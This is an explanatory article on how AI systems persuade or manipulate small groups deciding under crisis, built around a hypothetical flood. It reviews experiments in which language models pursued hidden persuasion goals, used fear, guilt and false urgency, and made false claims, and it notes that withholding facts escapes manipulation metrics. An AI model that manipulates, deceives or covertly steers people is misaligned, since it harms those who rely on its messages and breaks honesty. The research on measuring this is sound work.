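# AI Persuasion and Manipulation of Group Decisions in Crises

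## How a message can move a small group in a crisis

AI persuasion means using the output of an AI system to change what people believe or do. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to produce and respond to language. In an emergency, an LLM can reach a small group by radio, loudspeaker, phone alert, group chat or a private assistant on one person's phone. Its messages may change what the group decides, such as whether to evacuate or whom to help first. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that each test one part of this process.

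In a hypothetical flood, five people are on the second floor of a riverside apartment building late at night, with water in the lobby. The mobile network is down, but one of them has a battery radio. The only local station still on air runs on an AI system that reads out river levels and advice. The group can stay upstairs until daylight or walk out now along the north road, which was dry when they last looked. None of them knows which is safer.

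For the broadcast to change what happens to these people, it first has to reach them over a channel they listen to. Then it has to change what at least some of them believe about the water or the road. They discuss it, which can strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect. Then the group has to make a joint decision, and someone has to act on it. An experiment on individual beliefs covers only one of these steps.

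### Kinds of influence

The words for different kinds of influence overlap in everyday speech. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar, et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separates them clearly enough to use in experiments. Persuasion is the broadest term and covers any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. "Please leave the building now" is persuasion, even though it gives no reason.

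Rational persuasion works through facts and reasons that the listener can examine and reject. The radio voice might say, "The gauge upstream rose forty centimetres in the past hour, and the north road is still dry." The five can weigh that and check part of it by looking down the stairwell. But if the system also has a forecast that the road will flood at midnight and leaves it out, it gives them a slanted selection of the evidence, even though everything it says is true.

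Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's capacity to reason. For example, "Decent neighbours don't make the rescuers come back for them" contains nothing about the water or the road. If it works, it does so by making people feel guilty about staying. Deception is manipulation in which the speaker deliberately causes a false belief, such as by saying "The foundations have cracked" when no such report exists.

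Coercion restricts the options themselves. If the AI system that dispatches the boats says, "Leave now or no boat will come for you," it is making a threat. The same sentence is a useful warning if the current forces the boats to stop at midnight and the system has no say in it.

Nudging leaves the options open but changes how they appear. The voice could report that nine in ten households on the street got out safely by the north road or, equivalently, that one in ten ran into trouble. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear a 90% survival rate than when they hear a 10% fatality rate. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as separate from manipulation, but philosophers disagree about whether it is. Defenders of nudges point out that a speaker has to present the number one way or the other. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia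 of Philosophy, replies that a man on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into somebody, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door.

A harder example is "By three o'clock the water will be over your heads where you are standing." This is terrifying, but if the forecast is sound, the five need to hear it.

Cases like this are difficult for definitions of manipulation. A definition that requires manipulation to bypass reasoning completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, excludes guilt trips and nagging, because the target notices them and thinks about them. A definition that counts every non-rational influence includes a graphic picture of what smoking does, which few people would call manipulative. The philosopher Robert Noggle offers an account that suits emergencies. He judges an emotion by whether it fits the situation, and attention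 by whether it is on what is most relevant to the choice. The same sentence can raise a fear of drowning that fits if the building is about to flood but not if the water will stop at the lobby.

This also helps with emotional framing, which means presenting a choice so that fear, guilt, hope or another feeling favours one option. The AI could describe the rising water vividly and mention the dark road only in passing, or do the reverse. Both versions might be accurate, but they would push the five in opposite directions. Whether either version is manipulative depends on whether the risk it describes vividly is the one that matters more.

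Implied authority is the weight a message gains from its voice, role or channel, without any stated credentials. It can work as pressure. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient who isn't convinced by the case for a drug takes it anyway, because the doctor would be upset and it is awkward to resist someone in that role. The five don't need to worry about upsetting the radio voice, but it reaches them through a channel that normally carries official announcements. They may trust it as they would a flood engineer, without asking whether one is behind the message.

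Most of these definitions require an intention, and it is often unclear what, if anything, an LLM intends. "Steering" is a more modest term for a measurable shift in a group's decision towards an option, caused by the AI, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering can be dishonest and still turn out well, as when a lie gets all five people out alive. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm to a person's reasoning (process harm) from the harm of a bad result (outcome harm), and in a crisis one can easily occur without the other.

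### What people do with a warning

People almost always delay before taking protective action after a warning, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of research on public warnings. They spend much of that time on what researchers call milling, which means seeking confirmation from others and working out whether the danger applies to them. They do this whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. So the five people with the radio would talk before acting even if the message were perfect.

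People are more likely to act on a warning when their surroundings confirm the hazard, such as water on the stairs, and when they see or hear of others taking the recommended action. Seeing a family downstairs put on their coats may influence them more than another bulletin.

A message can shorten the delay before people act by telling them what to do, when and where, what the hazard could do to them, and who is speaking. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) found that longer warnings made people less inclined to search for and confirm information, and so shortened the delay. This helps when the warning is right, but looking for confirmation is also how people catch a warning that is wrong. LLMs are very good at producing complete, well-organised messages, and such a message from a mistaken system would remove some of that check.

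There is a similar tension over tone. The research that the National Academies review advises officials to state facts "authoritatively, confidently, and with certainty", even when parts of the message are ambiguous. The same review notes that people may disregard a source once they suspect it is withholding part of the truth. A human official who follows this advice presumably has some private sense of how shaky the forecast is. The five listeners can't tell from a confident synthetic voice whether anything similar lies behind it. (Most of this research predates AI announcers, and studies of AI-delivered alerts are recent.)

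Time pressure changes the process but does not eliminate it. People take less time to start protecting themselves when impact is near, and hurricane evacuees move faster as the storm approaches. Stress also seems to limit how much people take in. In some research on phone alerts, recipients read only a few words. With a shorter deadline, the five check less and have fewer chances to correct one another. Scarce information makes this worse, because they then have few sources besides the radio.

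*Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019) reviews decades of case studies and finds that mass panic is rare and that survivors commonly help each other, including strangers. But some evacuations are individualistic and badly coordinated, and about 15% of people freeze. Observers also often call a response "panic" afterwards, using information the survivors didn't have. For example, running from a building can be sensible at the time even if the building turns out to have been safe.

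Believing that people will panic can itself do harm, because it gives officials a reason to withhold information. Drury and colleagues report that a perceived lack of information makes the public more anxious, while information helps people act effectively. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, found the panic myth in 14 of the 21 sources reviewed, with links to restricted warnings and heavy-handed control. This evidence is limited, since 13 of the sources were theoretical and only one compared responders and others who believed the myths with those who didn't. Still, it would be a mistake to design the radio system to calm the five people by holding back the forecast.

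A group may also delay after deciding to leave. Households wait until the family is together, and they pack, fetch pets and secure the home before going. If one of the five has a child on the fourth floor, the group may fully accept the radio message and still be in the building an hour later.

### Inside the group

Suppose three of the five say they want to leave. The other two might now reconsider for either of two reasons, which *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) named informational and normative influence. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about reality. The two might think, for example, that the others know something about the road. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule or out of a sense of obligation. A person can go along with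 the group for normative reasons while privately thinking it is wrong.

To tell the two apart, Deutsch and Gerard adapted an experiment by Solomon Asch, in which people match the length of a line after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Lights on a panel appeared to show the choices of three other participants, but an experimenter controlled them. Some students were told that they were a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Out of 24 chances, members of these teams followed the false majority 12.47 times on average, compared with 5.92 times for students with no team.

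The prize was for accuracy, so copying a wrong answer hurt the team. Yet being on a team more than doubled the copying, and seven of the fifteen team members said, unprompted, that they felt obliged to the others. Drury and colleagues explain mutual help among disaster survivors by a shared identity, the sense of being in it together, and they note that people who share an identity also expect to agree. The shared identity that leads the five to carry each other's bags may therefore also discourage one of them from voicing a doubt.

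Deutsch and Gerard also found a simple way to reduce these errors. Students who wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper before seeing the others' choices made fewer than three on average.

High stakes may make people more likely to follow a group when the question is hard. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's line-judging experiment with 210 people in Bern. Under group pressure, participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when correct answers earned money. Judging lines is easy, however, and an earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader review, found that money reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. That study had only 90 participants, and the wider evidence on incentives is mixed. If the pattern holds, the danger of a flood at night would make people conform more, because it is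 hard to judge what to do.

Deutsch and Gerard also proposed, but did not test, that uncertainty can weaken the influence group members have on each other, because people who think everyone is guessing have little reason to treat the others' opinions as evidence. The five all know that nobody in the room has seen the river gauge. The radio voice apparently has, so it may gain informational influence as the neighbours lose it.

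*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) found that group members mostly discuss information they all had beforehand and information that supports the preferences they came in with. Researchers call the first tendency shared-information bias and study it with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member holds some of the facts and only the combined facts point to the best option.

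Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran a large version with 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. With one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. But on every member's fact sheet, the runner-up scored higher. Only 31% of the groups that worked without help chose the best city. If those groups had added up the facts they did mention, 60% would have chosen it, so failing to mention facts was only part of the problem.

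A radio broadcast is shared information, because all five people heard it. Suppose one of them also drove the north road an hour ago and saw water coming over a culvert, which none of the others know. The research suggests that the group will spend its time on the broadcast and may give her observation too little weight even if she brings it up. A message to one person's private assistant would start out like her observation, as something the others haven't heard.

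### From five opinions to one decision

How much does a change in individual minds change what the group does? The simplest case is a majority vote in which each person decides independently. Let p be the probability that any one of them chooses to leave. The group leaves if three, four or all five do, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick the three people who choose to leave, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. At p = 0.40 the terms are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which add up to 0.317.

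| Each person's probability of choosing to leave | Probability that a majority does |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.058 |
| 0.30 | 0.163 |
| 0.40 | 0.317 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.683 |

If the broadcast raises each person's probability from 0.40 to 0.50, the group's probability rises from 0.317 to 0.500, so a 10-point individual shift becomes an 18-point group shift. This amplification happens only when people are fairly evenly divided. A 10-point individual shift from 0.10 to 0.20 moves the group by only about 5 points.

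The calculation assumes that each person chooses independently, but the purpose of discussion is for people to influence each other. In the extreme case, four people copy whoever speaks first. The group is then as likely to leave as that one person, so raising everyone's probability of leaving from 0.40 to 0.50 raises the group's by the same 10 percentage points, with no amplification.

Copying can also work in the AI's favour. Suppose the message reaches only one of the five and raises that person's probability from 0.40 to 0.50. If the members vote independently, the group's probability rises by only about 3.5 percentage points, because one vote matters only when the other four split evenly. If the other four copy that person, it rises by 10 points. A message to one influential member could therefore have nearly three times the effect it would have if everyone voted independently.

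Members of real groups seem to be far from independent. Five people who each toss a coin will all get the same result about 6% of the time. In 254 of the 281 groups that Alsobay and colleagues studied, some of which had a facilitator, all five members reported the same decision. The design explains part of this agreement, since every member's sheet favoured the same city. But it means that if the five people in the building all agreed, an onlooker would learn very little about whether they were right.

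Many persuasion experiments ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a message. A 10-point rise on that scale is not a 10-point rise in the probability of choosing something, so it can't be put directly into the formula. Suppose the five people start with support for leaving of 20, 30, 45, 70 and 80, and each leaves if their support is above 50. Two would leave. Adding 10 points to everyone's support would bring the third person to 55, and a majority would leave. If the third person had started at 35 instead, the same 10 points would change nobody's choice. To learn how a message affects decisions, a researcher has to know how close people are to the threshold or observe what they do. Akbulut and colleagues do the latter by following their 0-to-100 belief question with tasks that ask participants to commit to something, including money.

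## AI against expert human persuaders

To sway a group's decision, an AI system usually has to change at least one member's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well current systems do this and whether skilled people can do as well. The team, largely from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 text conversations. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

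### Measuring a change of mind

The first three experiments measured changes in opinion. Each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten statements on UK policy by answering three questions on a 0-to-100 scale, and the researchers averaged the answers. Software then paired the participant at random with an AI that argued for the statement, a person who argued for it, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. They exchanged typed messages for up to ten turns, with medians of six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions again.

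The neutral chat is the control condition, needed because people also change their answers for reasons other than argument, such as having had more time to think. Suppose, with invented figures, that average agreement rises from 50 to 65 after a conversation with the persuasive AI and from 50 to 52 after the neutral chat. The AI's effect is then the difference between the two rises, 13 points. Partners were assigned at random, so the groups should be alike in other respects, and the conversation itself is the likely cause of those 13 points. The real analysis also adjusted for each person's starting answer, the issue, and how many of these conversations they had already had.

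### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The 132 "random laypeople" came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To find more persuasive laypeople, the researchers ran a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which statements to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

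| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, compared with the neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was therefore about 13 or 14 points each time. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters' gap shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. But their own persuasiveness rose by just 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.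 No layperson or debater had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The researchers also counted how many participants changed sides, which an average shift in ratings doesn't show, as the flood example illustrated. Among participants who began by opposing the statement, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

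The AI's advantage was less clear in *This House Debates AI* (2026), in which an LLM debated human experts in Oxford-style contests scored by independent raters. It won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 debaters. The raters generally scored it higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on most points of substance, including evidence. Judging who won a debate does not measure how much listeners changed their views. Still, an AI in a private chat has no expert opponent to point out what it left out, while a group may include someone who does that.

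The fourth experiment used money because people can change a rating without giving anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate some, all or none of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

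### What gave the AI its lead

In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI wrote about 294 words in under a second. For the second experiment, the researchers added a restricted version of the AI, delaying its replies by about 92 seconds and adjusting its instructions daily until its average reply was close to the debaters' in length. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one.

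This is good evidence that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write and how fast, but length and speed changed together, so either could be responsible. The restriction also applied to each reply, not to the whole conversation, and participants had longer conversations with the restricted AI (6.4 turns on average) than with the coached debaters (4.7). The restricted AI therefore wrote more per conversation, about 350 words compared with the debaters' 280, estimated by multiplying average turns by average reply length. The chat software also slowed the humans down, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer.

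Hackenburg and colleagues think that more words persuaded better because they contained more facts. They counted "fact-checkable claims", meaning statements that someone could look up, such as "The gauge upstream rose forty centimetres". The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After accounting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear further advantage to being an AI.

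Participants' ratings of their partners support the same conclusion. They rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned. The gap was only about half as large for how enjoyable the AI was and how well participants felt understood.

But the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and the figures don't fit perfectly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a new total of between four and five. That made them about as persuasive as a restricted AI that made about 12. So either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive than each of the AI's, or something else in their messages helped.

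A rival explanation is that LLMs win by sounding confident. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, after an LLM beat paid human persuaders in an online quiz. In the later experiments, the AI hedged less than the humans but also used fewer intensifying words, and adjusting for both didn't reduce its lead.

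### Information, training, size and personal data

The focus on facts came from an earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political statements, again with ratings before and after and a control group. The researchers randomly assigned the LLMs different instructions. LLMs told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some well-known psychological techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

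More information doesn't make every model more persuasive, however. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the information instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people. Their chatbots did better than political campaign videos. In the first experiment, talking to a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. But the information instruction made no difference overall. It helped some models slightly and cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13. In the *Science* study, by contrast, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, was among those that gained most from the instruction.

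Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in initial training adds about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, presumably because of post-training. The researchers also built a reward model, a second AI that scored at least a dozen possible replies for how persuasive they were likely to be, so the system could send the best one. This added 2.3 points to the open models they tested. With it, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

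For emergency planners, this matters more than how the models rank. A local radio station with its own generator and no internet connection could run a small model, and so could someone who wanted to impersonate the station.

Personalisation had a small effect. The researchers told the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and they also tried training on data that included age, gender and political views. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method added more than one point. But these were political arguments, and most of the personal data had little bearing on what the listener needed to know. A private assistant in the flooded building might have data showing that its user has a child on the fourth floor or can't walk far. Those facts change which action is best, so they could matter far more than age and party.

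### False claims and fading effects

In the *Science* study, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the LLMs' claims as accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that figure. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, for example, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

A direct test suggests that the models did not persuade people by making things up. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a plain-language account from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a likelier explanation for the false claims: a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones.

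In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A few errors may not matter much in a political conversation with 37 claims, but in the flood, a single false claim that the north road is dry could kill someone, even if the rest of the broadcast is accurate.

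The effects fade, but slowly. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained one month after conversations with GPT-4o. In the later study, between five and ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but it helps address the concern that participants may simply give the answer they think the researchers want, since they have little reason to keep doing that months later.

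Persuasion that fades slowly is still a danger in an emergency, because people act before it wears off. If the argument convinces the five people to walk out at midnight, changing their minds by spring won't undo the walkout.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had LLMs ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A persuasive chat raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat in the first experiment, and by 19.7 in the second.

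The methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, which surprised the researchers. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The instruction to give information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21 points. The eight methods in the second experiment all had fairly similar effects on signing, so a correlation would have been hard to detect there. But the experiments also differed in whom they influenced: opinions shifted mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who did.

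If evacuation works the same way, a dense bulletin about river levels might change the mind of someone who wanted to stay, but not get anyone to actually leave. Someone who already wanted to leave might need only a time and a route. This fits research on warnings, which finds that people act sooner when a message tells them what to do, when and where.

Signing is a yes-or-no choice, so a shift of this kind can be used in the majority formula. Suppose that private assistants raise each of the five people's probability of choosing to leave from 0.40 to 0.60, about as large a shift as in the second petition experiment. If the five then vote independently, the probability that a majority chooses to leave rises from 0.317 to 0.683. The 0.683 figure is probably too high for a real flood, because typing a name is much easier than walking down a dark road.

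### From a chat window to a flooded building

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, so we can only infer how the results apply to the five people with the radio. Outside a paid survey, people may also be unwilling to spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot.

A one-way radio broadcast of an AI-written message would probably be less persuasive than a chat with the AI, but it could still change minds. In the *Science* study, some participants only read a 200-word message. The message shifted their views by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did, about two thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. An announcer speaking at an ordinary pace of around 150 words a minute could read such a message aloud in under a minute and a half.

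A private assistant that speaks aloud could hold a conversation, but it would lose much of its advantage in how much it can say. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say, and a frightened listener may well interrupt. A neighbour who disagrees can also talk several times faster than the debaters could type. The AI would still be persuasive. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did as well as the coached elite debaters, who moved people by nearly ten points.

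Some studies have tested spoken AI persuasion directly. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue aloud in clips of up to 30 seconds. It moved opinions more than a control conversation did, but only 24 people took part, and they could also read a transcript on screen. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people spoke by phone with AI voices that tried to change their political views. Male- and female-sounding voices were equally persuasive overall, although female-sounding voices did worse when arguing for positions that clashed with gender stereotypes.

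Long written replies may also lose their advantage in an emergency. Some people read only the first few words of a phone alert, and someone who skims a chatbot's replies gets something closer to the restricted AI. The first messages may also matter most. Moore and colleagues asked participants for their opinion after every message. About half barely changed their minds, while the rest tended to shift a good deal early on and then drift partway back. In a flood, people might act on the early shift before they have time to reconsider.

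The chat partners were anonymous strangers, so they had little of the authority that an emergency broadcast implies. That authority could make the radio voice more persuasive than one would expect from the experiments.

These studies differ from the flood most in their subject matter. They dealt with policy, on which people can disagree indefinitely, whereas whether the north road is passable is a matter of fact. The quiz by Liu and colleagues comes closer because its questions had correct answers. Participants earned money for choosing the right one of two options while a partner argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. They knew the advice might not be helpful. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, argued for the right answer, people chose it 89% of the time, compared with 85% when a paid human did. When it argued for the wrong answer, people chose the wrong answer 46%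 of the time, compared with 35% for humans. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, but overall the misleading advice made people less accurate.

So the AI's lead over humans was larger when it was misleading people than when it was helping them. One reason may be that there was little room to improve on 85%. People also became less willing to follow the AI as the quiz went on, which didn't happen with human persuaders. A ten-question quiz gives people a chance to notice that their adviser is unreliable, but the five people in the building may have to decide only once.

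## Measuring manipulation and emotional pressure

Most persuasion experiments record only whether people change their minds after talking to an AI, not whether they heard good reasons or felt frightened or guilty. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both the AI's methods and their effects in nine studies of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 participants. Each study covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country (the UK, the US or India).

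Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning, and it counts even if the attempt at manipulation fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. Both are hard to observe in an experiment, so the researchers used a proxy for each. For process harm, they measured propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative cues. For outcome harm, they measured efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change after contact with the model.

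### How the DeepMind studies worked

About two thirds of the participants chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges while it pursued a goal they didn't know about, such as getting them to oppose a policy or favour a particular investment fund. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues. For the other half, they gave it the goal but no such cues, and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. The remaining participants, the control group, read information cards instead.

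The cards were one-sided too. For example, someone assigned to hear the case for a risky fund saw three points in its favour and three against the safer fund. So the studies compare a slanted conversation with slanted reading. The AI's effect would probably look larger compared with a neutral chat, which Hackenburg and colleagues used.

Participants gave their view on a 0-to-100 scale before and after. Those who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards counted as changing sides if they crossed 50. Those who began neutral or already in agreement counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80.

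The researchers then ran two tests of action. In the first, they asked participants for a commitment that involved no money, either signing a petition or agreeing to consult an adviser. In the second, they asked participants to risk or give up some of their bonus pay by donating it to a campaign group, staking it on the portfolio they had just chosen, or spending it on a short trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

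### Results by subject and country

These percentages come from the numbers of participants in each condition.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal only | AI told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
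| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which can make a difference sound larger than a comparison of percentages does. In finance, 316 people strengthened their view after talking to the AI that used manipulative cues and 328 didn't, which gives odds of 0.96. With the cards, 99 did and 489 didn't, which gives odds of 0.20. The odds ratio is therefore about 4.8, although the share of people who strengthened their view was only about three times as high with the AI (49%) as with the cards (17%).

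The AI did best in finance, where it clearly beat the cards on both measures of belief and on staking money. In public policy, it changed more beliefs and won more signatures than the cards did, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, it had no clear effect on either kind of action, and when given only a hidden goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safety training made it stick closely to its script on health. Participants found it more repetitive there and rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in the policy studies.

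But the ranking of subjects also depends on the cards. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, strengthened the views of 58% of people, while the finance cards strengthened the views of only 17%. The AI using manipulative cues strengthened more views in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but it looks weaker in health because it is compared with cards that did so well. The five people in the flooded building have only one radio station, and what an AI adds will likewise depend on what else they can hear.

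A weakness of the finance money test is that it appears to count anyone who staked the bonus on their final portfolio, even if they had ignored the AI's advice. They may have staked it simply because talking the decision over made them more confident in it.

Responses varied by country in all three subject areas. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action but less likely to strengthen their view. However, these comparisons pooled people who talked to the AI with those who read cards, so they show that people in different countries respond differently to this kind of task, but not that the AI had more influence in one country than another.

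### Counting manipulative cues

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues in the model's replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the listener
- casting doubt on the listener's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second LLM judged whether each reply in the policy studies contained manipulative cues. When Gemini was instructed to use them, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When it had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues, 8.8% did. The most common cues were fear, guilt and maligning another group.

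The judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples that outside experts had labelled. On a harder set, made up largely of borderline replies, it matched human labels only 57% of the time. The researchers also asked experts to label a small sample of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and slightly below 0 with laypeople. These low scores may be due less to the judge than to the cues, since people don't agree on what counts as one.

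Appeals to fear are especially hard to label in an emergency. The study's definition covers only dangers that a speaker exaggerates or makes up, so a judge couldn't classify the radio voice's three o'clock warning from a transcript without knowing the forecast.

None of the eight cues covers withholding information. If an AI calmly gave only true facts about the north road but withheld the forecast that it will flood, it would score zero for propensity and might still get all five people killed.

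### Why more cues didn't mean more success

In the policy studies, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with a cue, but 49% of people changed sides with the instruction and 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all three subjects, the instruction clearly helped in three of twelve comparisons, all of which measured beliefs rather than actions.

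Two of those three were in health, where the researchers didn't count cues, so it isn't clear that cues were responsible. Participants in the health studies also rated the AI with this instruction as more knowledgeable and more helpful than the one without it, so the cause may just have been that they preferred talking to it.

In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the AI had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources. No individual cue was clearly linked to action. These are only correlations, and the causation may partly run the other way. If a model appeals to guilt when someone is already resisting, guilt will be associated with less belief change even if it helps a little.

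A simpler explanation is that most of the persuasion was ordinary argument. Efficacy counts every change of mind, whatever caused it, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy. If facts caused most of the persuasion, as they seem to have done in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, efficacy would be high with or without manipulative cues. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can change people's minds, but little evidence of how it does so.

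The experiment also provides little evidence about harm. The researchers couldn't ethically push people into serious losses, so they kept the stakes low. They also assigned the AI's side at random, so talking someone into the safer fund counted as much as talking them into the risky one. To tell whether people end up worse off, an experiment needs options that are clearly better and worse.

### An assistant with a hidden goal

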